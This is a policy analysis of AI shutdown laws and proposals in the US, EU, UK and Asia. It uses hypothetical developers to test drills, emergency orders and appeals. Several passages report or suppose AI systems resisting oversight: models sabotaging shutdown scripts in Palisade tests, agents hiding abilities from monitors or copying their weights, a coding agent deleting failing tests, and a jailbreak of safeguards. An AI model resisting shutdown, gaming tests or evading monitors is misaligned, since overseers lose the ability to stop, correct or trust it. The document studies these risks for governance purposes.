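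The bill also placed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. A cluster counted if its theoretical speed was at least 10^20 operations a second, at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. The operator could then have stopped a developer's systems if the developer had lost control of them or refused to act.

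### SB 53 and Newsom's order

When Senator Wiener tried again in 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed something much weaker. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an amendment requiring large developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, and calls it "a disclosure requirement only".

The enacted SB 53 does not include even this disclosure requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which a company can do without mentioning a shutdown switch. The disclosure would have cost companies almost nothing. A developer that had to answer "no" would have faced awkward questions from customers, and one that falsely answered "yes" would have risked breaking the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic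 risk. But a sincere "yes" might still have been wrong, because the amendment did not require developers to test the switch.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which takes up the idea of a shutdown switch that somebody has verified. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. Verification is an advance on the amendment that was dropped from SB 53. But an executive order instructs state agencies, which can use such a standard in their own plans and perhaps in their contracts to buy AI. A general duty on developers like the one in SB 1047 would need a statute.

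### A switch for the person in the room

The EU AI Act gives the deployer the ability to shut a system down. Under Article 14, the developer must supply a high-risk system that its overseers can interrupt with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a single output. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

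The phrase "safe state" addresses the risk that stopping a system will itself cause harm, which the American texts treat mostly as a matter of critical infrastructure. Stopping a tool that ranks CVs only leaves the CVs unranked, but if a nurse stops an AI system that adjusts a ventilator, the machine must keep ventilating the patient at a safe setting and preferably sound an alarm. The developer has to work out what a safe halt is for each product, which is feasible because a high-risk system has a stated purpose. It would be much harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer does not know what customers have connected to it.

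Article 14 covers a high-risk system built on Harrow's model, but not the model. Each stop button also works only locally, so if a triage tool starts making the same mistake in 200 hospitals, staff in each hospital have to notice and press their own button. Article 20 requires the developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act, but doesn't require it to build a remote switch in advance.

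Montana considered a similar duty for AI that runs critical infrastructure, close to the safety brakes Microsoft proposed in 2023. The state's Right to Compute Act mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. As introduced in 2025, it would also have required operators of facilities controlled wholly or partly by AI to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Each year, operators would have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

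The legislature removed both requirements before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act in April 2025. The Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a comparable one, and the operator may write the policy after deploying the system. This kind of switch should have been the easiest to require, because most waterworks ran without AI until recently and the same organisation controls both the AI system and the plant.

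### The federal bills

Section (b) of the AI Kill Switch Act contains the most detailed list of abilities in any of these texts. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a system from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
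- shut the system down

The list does not mention training, but a government lawyer could argue that "shut down" includes halting a training run that has already used more than $100 million of computing. A developer would answer that everything else on the list concerns a model in use. SB 1047 avoided this dispute by including training in its definition of shutdown.

The power to suspend particular users is broader than it looks, because it covers the risk of any violation of law or of the company's own terms of service, as well as the risk of a serious incident. The Secretary can also be the one to identify the risk. An emergency order under section (c) would still require a covered incident, but the company would have to be ready to cut off a "use pattern" because of a risk the government has identified. A pattern such as repeated questions about viruses would include many innocent biologists.

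When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider, but need not require, a separate list of graduated measures. They include slowing the system, reducing its computing power, restricting one capability, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The list contains most of what a hospital that relies on the system would want. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes reducing computing power and disabling individual capabilities as abilities that companies would have to maintain, but the bill lets the Secretary leave both out of the rules.

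The duty covers companies that offer a costly system, or a product built on one, to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up that released its first model in January 2027 would have earned nothing from it in 2026, so it would fall outside the duty for at least its first year, even if the model were the most capable in the world. The Secretary could close this gap, because the bill requires annual updates of the definitions.

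A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, but a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption is sensible because a company that finds a broken switch in a drill can repair it without a fine, so it has no reason to avoid drills. However, section (b) does not require any drills, and the bill's audit takes place only after an emergency order. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards. That deadline falls three months after the binding rules are due, so companies might have to build their switches before they see the guidance.

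Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), it would require advanced models sold in the US to have a kill switch, and the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, objecting that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

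Paul's example is less absurd than he meant it to sound, because a hospital does need to be able to switch off software that checks prescriptions, and Article 14 will require this in the EU if the software is high-risk. The objection is stronger against a mandate with vague boundaries, which might burden small software firms. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill address that problem. Neither bill fully deals with software that depends on a large model. If the prescription software runs on such a model, it stops working when the developer shuts the model down, and the doctors may not know this.

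The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt. The objection closed only the shortcut, so the bill could still go through the ordinary procedure until this Congress ends, though that is unlikely. The day before the vote, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

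Lieu is more hopeful about the House bill, and said in November that Congress could pass it before the term ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, so the idea will probably return in January if the bill fails now. In its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees emerging bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

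### What a credible test would involve

A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, so a legal duty needs further justification. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a commercial argument from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers with reliable controls would win customers their competitors could not. If Beall is right, though, companies will build reliable controls without a law. The better reason for a duty is that customers and officials cannot see whether the controls work, but this justifies a duty only if the duty includes a test.

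Suppose Harrow's own data centres handle 70% of its model's requests, a cloud company handles 25%, and machines in customers' buildings handle the remaining 5%. In a test, Harrow's engineers stop their own servers in five minutes. The cloud company takes 40 minutes because the only employee with the right permission is asleep. The last customer to answer the phone turns off its machines after nine hours. Harrow could truthfully announce that it had stopped the model for most users in five minutes, but the full shutdown took nine hours.

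The test should therefore start with a list of every running copy of the model, including those Harrow's researchers use internally. Harrow also has to decide beforehand what counts as stopped. A reasonable definition would be that no copy under its control answers a request and no agent built on the model still holds a working password.

Someone has to be willing to shut the system down. If Harrow's $6 billion of revenue all came from this model, each hour of a full shutdown would cost it about $685,000, before any refunds. A junior engineer on a night shift may well wait for a manager's approval, and the manager for the chief executive's. A drill would show how long this takes if it came unannounced and used the staff who happened to be on duty, but not if the company scheduled it for a time when its best engineers were present.

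Harrow can't turn off the whole service every month as a test, but it can rehearse the complete procedure on a duplicate of the service and then run it for real in one region at a time, with notice to customers. These tests will miss faults that appear only at full scale, such as those caused when every customer's software tries to reconnect at once. An occasional larger interruption, like a hospital's test of its backup generators, would catch more of these faults but would inconvenience customers.

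Fallback deserves as much attention as the switch. A service that depends on the model can move to an earlier version, a rival's model or human staff. If Harrow keeps only enough chips to run the earlier version for 20% of normal traffic, it has to decide in advance to serve hospitals before games studios. The earlier version may also share the fault that caused the shutdown, particularly if Harrow trained both on the same data. A rival may not have the capacity to take on thousands of customers in an hour, and its model may respond differently to instructions that a hospital has tuned for Harrow's model.

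Human staff may be a less safe fallback than they seem, because a triage nurse who has relied on the tool for two years may have lost some speed and confidence without it. A ward can only find out by working a shift without the system. The introduced version of Montana's Act was better on this point than any of the federal texts because it included an annual test of running the facility without AI.

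The test should end with a restart. A company will hesitate to stop a service that takes two days to bring back, but it can act on weaker evidence if a restart takes an hour. An outside observer should record the times and failures, and the company should repeat the test after any large change to how it serves the model. SB 1047's annual auditor could have done this observing, and California's new verification organisations could do it once the state designates some.

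### Copies that nobody can reach

In 2024, open-source supporters worried that SB 1047 would require developers to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded. Limiting the duty to models the developer controls addressed that worry, but it also means that developers who permanently give up control of their models have no such duty. A company could therefore escape the duty by publishing its weights and closing its own service, though few companies with billions in subscription income would want to.

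The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limit. A download page is probably not a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so a company that only publishes weights would not be covered, even if it were rich enough to be. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available. But a wider definition would not give Linden, the small hypothetical company that publishes its weights, any power over copies on other people's machines.

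Supporters have two decent replies. One is that closed models already cause enough trouble that an imperfect rule covering them is better than none. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, justifies the bill by pointing to "advanced closed-weight models", which Lieu says are already hacking other companies without authorisation.

The other reply is that somebody can usually stop a large open-weight model, even if its developer can't. The biggest models need racks of expensive chips, so many users rent access from a hosting company. Linden's second model cost about $167 million to train. If a cloud company earned $500 million a year from hosting it, the AI Kill Switch Act would require that company to be able to stop the copies it hosts, even though Linden would be exempt. SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on cluster operators for their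 very large customers.

This second reply weakens as models shrink. Linden's $8 million distilled model might run on a handful of chips in an office, where no law in this section would require a shutdown switch. The shutdown duty is a good rule for hosted models but close to useless for small open ones. The only effective control on small open models is a decision made before release, which has all the difficulties of licensing.

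### The switch as a target, and models that resist it

A command that disconnects every customer is attractive to a hostile government, a blackmailer or an angry employee. Misusing it could do more damage than most of the incidents it is meant to stop, because hospitals and banks would lose the service at the same time. A false alarm could have the same effect.

Developers can already shut down the models they host, so a legal duty does not create this power. It may make shutdown faster and easier, which also helps attackers. The usual protection is to require two people to approve a full shutdown, but each extra approval adds delay in a real emergency. Developers can reduce this conflict by letting one engineer suspend an account or slow the model, and requiring two only for a full shutdown. Being able to restart quickly also makes an attack less rewarding.

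Lieu's bill would leave the switches with the companies and, as Anadolu Agency points out, would not give Homeland Security access to developers' servers. This also matters because a government-held remote control would be a single target for anyone who wanted to shut down several companies' systems at once. The bill would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information requests, so a description of how a switch works would not become public that way.

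The model itself may also interfere with a shutdown. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a task, even when their instructions told them to leave it alone. A company can put the switch on a separate machine that the model cannot access, which cuts the network connection or the power using passwords that no AI agent holds. This is straightforward for a chatbot but harder for an agent that helps run the company's own servers, because its job may require some of the same permissions.

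A serious drill would therefore include a list of every agent that can reach the shutdown controls and a trial in which testers instruct an agent to resist shutdown. Lieu's bill treats interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, outside such tests, as a covered incident that the company must report within 15 days. If a model copied its weights to machines elsewhere, the developer, like Linden, would be unable to stop a copy it does not control. SB 1047 would have required developers to have both a shutdown capability and protection against theft or misuse of the model in place before training began.

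## The power to order a shutdown

A company that has rehearsed using its shutdown switch well must still decide when to use it, and some legislators want a public authority to be able to make that decision instead. Frazier (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen in the Lawfare essay *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have not settled who would give the order, what it would turn off or what would justify it. The table adds three more questions: whom the order binds, how quickly they can challenge it, and the penalty for disobeying it.

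| Question | AI Kill Switch Act, section (c) | EU AI Act, Article 79 | EU AI Act, Article 93 | UK amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Pending | Usable since 2 August 2026 for duties that already apply | Usable since 2 August 2026 | Not adopted |
| Who orders? | Secretary of Homeland Security | A national authority | European Commission | Secretary of State |
| On what finding? | A covered incident has occurred | The system breaks the Act | The measure is necessary and appropriate | AI has helped to compromise a network, with a catastrophic risk |
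| Against whom? | Large companies that offer hosted AI | Developers and others in the supply chain | Developers of general-purpose models | Data centres and the AI systems in them |
| How far? | Full shutdown | Recall | Recall | Shutdown of a whole data centre |
| How fast is a challenge? | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a court | Usually a hearing before the order, then national courts | EU General Court | High Court, if officials step in themselves |
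| What does defiance cost? | Up to $20 million a day | A national ban, and fines for the breach | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Officials may turn systems off |

### Section (c) of the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence arm. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement.

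Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds, all outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- the system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
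- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Loss of control is by far the broadest of these. If a customer asks a coding agent built by the hypothetical developer Harrow to make failing software tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. If it also changed a safety restriction without permission, its conduct would match one of the bill's own examples. The sabotage clause is also broad, because it doesn't require the saboteur to be the AI system, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might create a covered incident too.

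Yet the list leaves out a case that many people would consider more urgent, where Harrow's own tests show that its released model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. This would not be a covered incident, so the Secretary could not order Harrow to do anything until someone used the model to kill at least 10 people, unless the model had also hidden the ability.

After a covered incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order may include any of the measures that companies would have to be able to take, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The words "may include" suggest that the Secretary could also choose other measures, such as slowing the model. Under the proportionality standard, the deleted tests would probably not justify an order.

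The proportionality test has a serious gap because it compares the order with the incident, but not with the damage the order would do. Elsewhere the bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. A court might read the same concern into the word "proportionate", but the drafters could have added it to the test explicitly.

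A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable:

- preserve the model's weights and telemetry, meaning the technical records of what it did
- notify operators and users of the order and its likely effect on them, as far as is practicable
- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order

The department must then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights matters because investigators need the model to find out what went wrong, and because destroying it would make the shutdown irreversible. The notice to users is of limited use because the company has to send it while carrying out the order, so a hospital might learn of the order as its software stops.

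The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the company and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report, no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it.

#### Challenging the order

If the Secretary orders a full shutdown at 9 a.m. on a Monday, Harrow has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration. The petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and silence counts as refusal, so Harrow may have no answer until the following Monday. With annual revenue of $6 billion, it will have lost about $115 million by then.

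The rule on silence is better for Harrow than it looks, because it stops the department from leaving the petition unanswered for months. But it also lets the Secretary refuse without giving reasons, and the official who gave the order also decides the petition.

Harrow can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not clearly require it to petition the Secretary first, so a well-prepared company would probably go to court on the first day. Appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill neither removes that power nor sets a deadline for the court. For a company losing $16 million a day, whether the court suspends the order during review would matter far more than its final judgment.

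#### Defying the order

Breaking section (c) could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for the bill's other duties. The Secretary must give notice and a hearing before imposing a penalty, and must consider the company's culpability, good faith and earlier violations.

The maximum penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. A full shutdown would cost Harrow less than that, so it has a financial reason to obey. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would, on paper, lose less by paying the fine. But the Attorney General could still ask a federal court to order the shutdown, and defying a court can lead to further fines and even prison. The court order is therefore the main deterrent for the largest companies, but it may take longer to get than the emergency allows.

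The bill's 30-day exemption for technical defects also covers section (c). If Harrow receives a shutdown order and finds that its switch doesn't work, it could have up to 30 days to repair it without penalty while the model keeps running. Allowing 30 days makes sense when a drill reveals the defect, but not in an emergency.

### The European Union's three powers

The AI Act puts the first responsibility on the developer. As soon as a developer has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and to tell its distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause and inform the national authority. Article 20 can apply before anyone is hurt. For example, a triage tool that no longer reaches the accuracy stated in its instructions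 could trigger it. The article is among the duties postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act.

#### National authorities: Article 79

Article 79 lets the authorities that supervise products in each member state act against AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must evaluate whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to bring the system into line, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days.

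The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU. If it does not, the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the system on its national market, or to withdraw or recall it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

A company also has a right to be heard before the order, normally with at least 10 working days to respond. Together with the 15 days for correction, this could keep a dangerous system in use for five weeks after the authority finds the breach. In urgent cases the authority can hold the hearing after the order and set a much shorter deadline.

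Authorities have been able to use Article 79 since 2 August 2026, but only to enforce duties that already apply. They could act against a system that reads employees' emotions at work, because the Act has prohibited most such systems since February 2025. An inaccurate CV-ranking tool would be harder to act against, since the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Fines for prohibited practices can already reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the high-risk duties.

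#### The Commission: Article 93

Models have their own procedure. Under Article 93 the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to:

- take steps to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

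The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify a model. For Harrow, the maximum is 3% of turnover, or $180 million, equal to nine days of the maximum American penalty.

Oddly, the text sets a weaker condition for withdrawing or recalling a model than for the milder step of reducing its risk. Only the measure on reducing risk depends on an evaluation, while a withdrawal or recall just has to be "necessary and appropriate". But EU courts apply a general principle of proportionality, and would surely expect the Commission to have strong evidence before removing a model from the market.

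Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission will probably prefer this route, since a developer has less reason to sue over commitments it wrote itself. A developer normally has about two months to challenge a measure in the EU's General Court, and the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

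The power applies from 2 August 2026, but developers of models on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so in practice the power is strongest against newer models.

A recall under the Act is also narrower than a shutdown. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system*, but not of a model, and the Commission's authority covers only the EU market. Harrow could withdraw its model from Europe and keep serving everyone else from the same data centre in Texas. For Linden's published weights, a recall would remove only the download page, not the copies people had already downloaded.

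### Britain: a shutdown power refused

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent co-sponsors. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI. According to ControlAI's page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argued that AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

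The clause, set out in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. So the minister would have needed evidence of an existing compromise, but could have acted before anybody died.

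NC12 included more provisions on preparation than the American bill does. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, run regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels for receiving a direction. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have had seven days to lay the direction and the reasons for it before Parliament.

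The clause deals less carefully with defiance. It makes it an offence to break the requirements on preparation, but not expressly to ignore the shutdown direction. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence, or was about to, regulations could let officials close premises and turn systems off themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. Read literally, the clause offers compensation only to operators whose systems officials have turned off, and not to an operator that obeyed at once. An operator with doubts about the order would therefore have a small financial reason to wait for the officials.

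Targeting data centres also has drawbacks. An order to close one would stop everything running there, which might include a bank's website and a hospital's records as well as the AI system. A British order would not stop a model that serves British users from a data centre in Virginia.

MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026 and voted on three amendments, but not on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, arguing that ministers lacked a clear power to direct an emergency shutdown.

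The government refused in September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). This is true, but NC12 made a narrower claim. If an agent running in a data centre in Slough were attacking the water supply, ministers would want it stopped even if they could not control AI worldwide.

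Part of the bill may already cover that case. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated bodies for national security purposes, and the bill brings data centres into regulation. As introduced, the bill set a maximum penalty of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover for defying a direction. Parliament may see less of these directions than of orders under NC12. In committee, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later Spencer complained that the minister had put the position slightly differently in a letter, as a "default position" of laying copies (Hansard (2026)).

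#### The October clause

The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Commentators disagree about how strong the clause is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A foreign developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, argues in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, that the clause is too narrow. He objects that it lets the government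 gather information only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, so near misses go unreported unless companies volunteer them. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Both may be partly right, since a power to investigate can apply in few cases and still be intrusive when it does. Neither describes a power to order a shutdown. The Lords added the clause to the bill, and MPs debated it in late November. On 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming", so the clause is pending, like the rest of it.

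The prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants an international agreement instead. One of the four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Burnham's government has not said whether these people would work for the developer or for a state.

### South Korea, China and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. If the science ministry investigates and finds that a company has broken certain duties, such as labelling AI-generated content or managing the risks of very large models, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. If a model breaks the safety duties, the company might have to suspend it. But the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which Harrow earns in under two minutes, and the government has promised not to impose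 fines for at least the first year. Compliance therefore depends on a company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry, which in South Korea may matter more than the fine.

China's powers are in force and much stronger. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report it to the authorities. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which usually means blocking it.

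This blocking power shows that a state willing to control its network this tightly can cut its population off from a foreign model, or at least make access difficult. Illegal content in China includes political speech that the authorities dislike, so they could use the power to block a model for its political output as well as for being dangerous. A company can sue, but suing does not normally suspend the order, and a challenge to the internet regulator is unlikely to succeed in a Chinese court.

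Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have allowed shutdown orders without an incident having occurred. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. As introduced, the Act let a minister order anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could file the order in the Federal Court, which would make it enforceable like a court order. The main difficulty was that the bill left the definition of "high-impact system" to later regulations, so companies could not tell from the text whether the power would apply to them.

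### Acting on risk or after harm

There is a good case for waiting until an incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown. A court can check whether an incident happened, but a risk is a forecast, and forecasts about new AI models have often been wrong in both directions. Officials also have an incentive to order shutdowns too readily, because the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent but probably not for an unnecessary shutdown. If they can act on risk alone, they may act too often, or use risk as a pretext.

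The best argument for acting early is that some harms cannot be undone. Harrow can restart a service the morning after a shutdown, but it cannot recover weights that its model has copied to a stranger's server. A rule that requires 10 deaths before a shutdown also accepts those deaths as necessary to justify acting.

As a rough example, suppose officials learn that Harrow's model may help someone cause a $10 billion disaster within a week. Shutting the model down for that week would cost Harrow about $115 million in revenue. If it also cost customers $385 million, the total would be $500 million, and the shutdown would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 5%. If disabling one ability would remove the danger just as well and cost only $20 million, it would be worthwhile if the chance were above 0.2%.

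At exactly 5%, 19 shutdowns in 20 would prevent nothing, even if officials made the right decision every time. The officials would look foolish, and hospitals and banks would lose patience with them. That is a practical reason not to order a full shutdown over a modest risk, even where the arithmetic supports it. The reason is much weaker for slowing a model or disabling one ability, because a false alarm then does much less harm.

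Section (c) falls between the two positions. Several of its covered incidents require no injury, but the Secretary would need a completed incident to order any measure, whether slowing Harrow's model for an hour or shutting it down entirely. The bill lists graduated measures for cases with "evidence of a credible risk". If that lower condition also applied to limited orders, the Secretary could respond to the nerve-agent finding by ordering Harrow to disable that ability, but would still need an incident to shut down the whole system.

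The EU's law lets regulators act on risk more readily, but for high-risk systems it usually requires a breach of the Act as well. This gives companies some certainty, since one that follows the rules is unlikely to face an order. But a new danger may not break any rule, so the power to act against systems that comply but are still dangerous is important.

### Company discretion or state power

Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the decision entirely to the companies. They have the logs, they know which customers depend on the model, and their engineers can act in minutes, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other officials first. Leaving the decision to companies would also prevent a minister from using a shutdown to punish a critic of the government. Section (c) defines loss of control broadly enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions, and an order under it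 takes effect before anyone outside the government has reviewed it.

However, the company also has the most to lose from stopping, and it does not bear most of the harm if it carries on. If Harrow and a rival discover the same flaw, each may also wait because whichever stops first loses customers to the other. An order covering both removes that problem. A government may also know things that no single company does, for example that a foreign intelligence service is using several developers' models in one campaign.

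An order could also help a company that is willing to shut down. If Harrow shuts down voluntarily, its customers may sue for breach of contract, whereas a binding order would usually give it a good defence. The AI Kill Switch Act does not state this, but it could easily add a sentence to protect companies that obey. The bill also offers no compensation for a mistaken order, which NC12 provided in part. This would make officials consider the financial cost of an order, though a minister worried about paying compensation might hesitate when speed matters.

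British ministers also object that state power may drive developers away. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that the UK could lose access to frontier models if it forces rules on AI firms, since American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of these models (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

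These figures support Reynolds only modestly. Britain has no general AI statute, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, although other rules, such as data protection law, might. Even if AI rules caused all of the remaining gap, they would account for only four releases in a hundred. Access can also fail without any regulation. LBC recounts a September *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. By October the institute again had early access to major US models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A rarely used emergency power would probably worry developers less than routine testing duties, which apply to every release.

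Even without a shutdown statute, governments can use older and vaguer laws, as the order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests. A company might reasonably prefer a statute that defines the trigger, limits the response and names a court.

A shutdown order is needed most when a company will not or cannot stop its own system, and section (c) is weakest in that case. The Secretary can fine Harrow, inspect it and take it to court, but none of this stops a model while Harrow's managers refuse to shut it down or its engineers have lost control of it. Someone else then has to cut off the computing power. NC12 gave officials that ability through the data centres. SB 1047 would have required the operators of large computing clusters to be able to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover a cloud company that serves Harrow's model to customers, but not a landlord that only rents Harrow the building and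 the chips.

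## Two events of 2026 as tests of the shutdown rules

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to switch off two frontier models, although it had no shutdown statute. Weeks later OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and no authority ordered it to stop anything. This section tests four shutdown texts against these events. SB 1047 and NC12 never became law, the AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, and the European Commission could not use Article 93 until 2 August, so the question is how each text's wording would have applied to the facts.

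### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

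That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

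Accounts of the Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and on its own staff. By about 10 p.m. both models were off for everyone.

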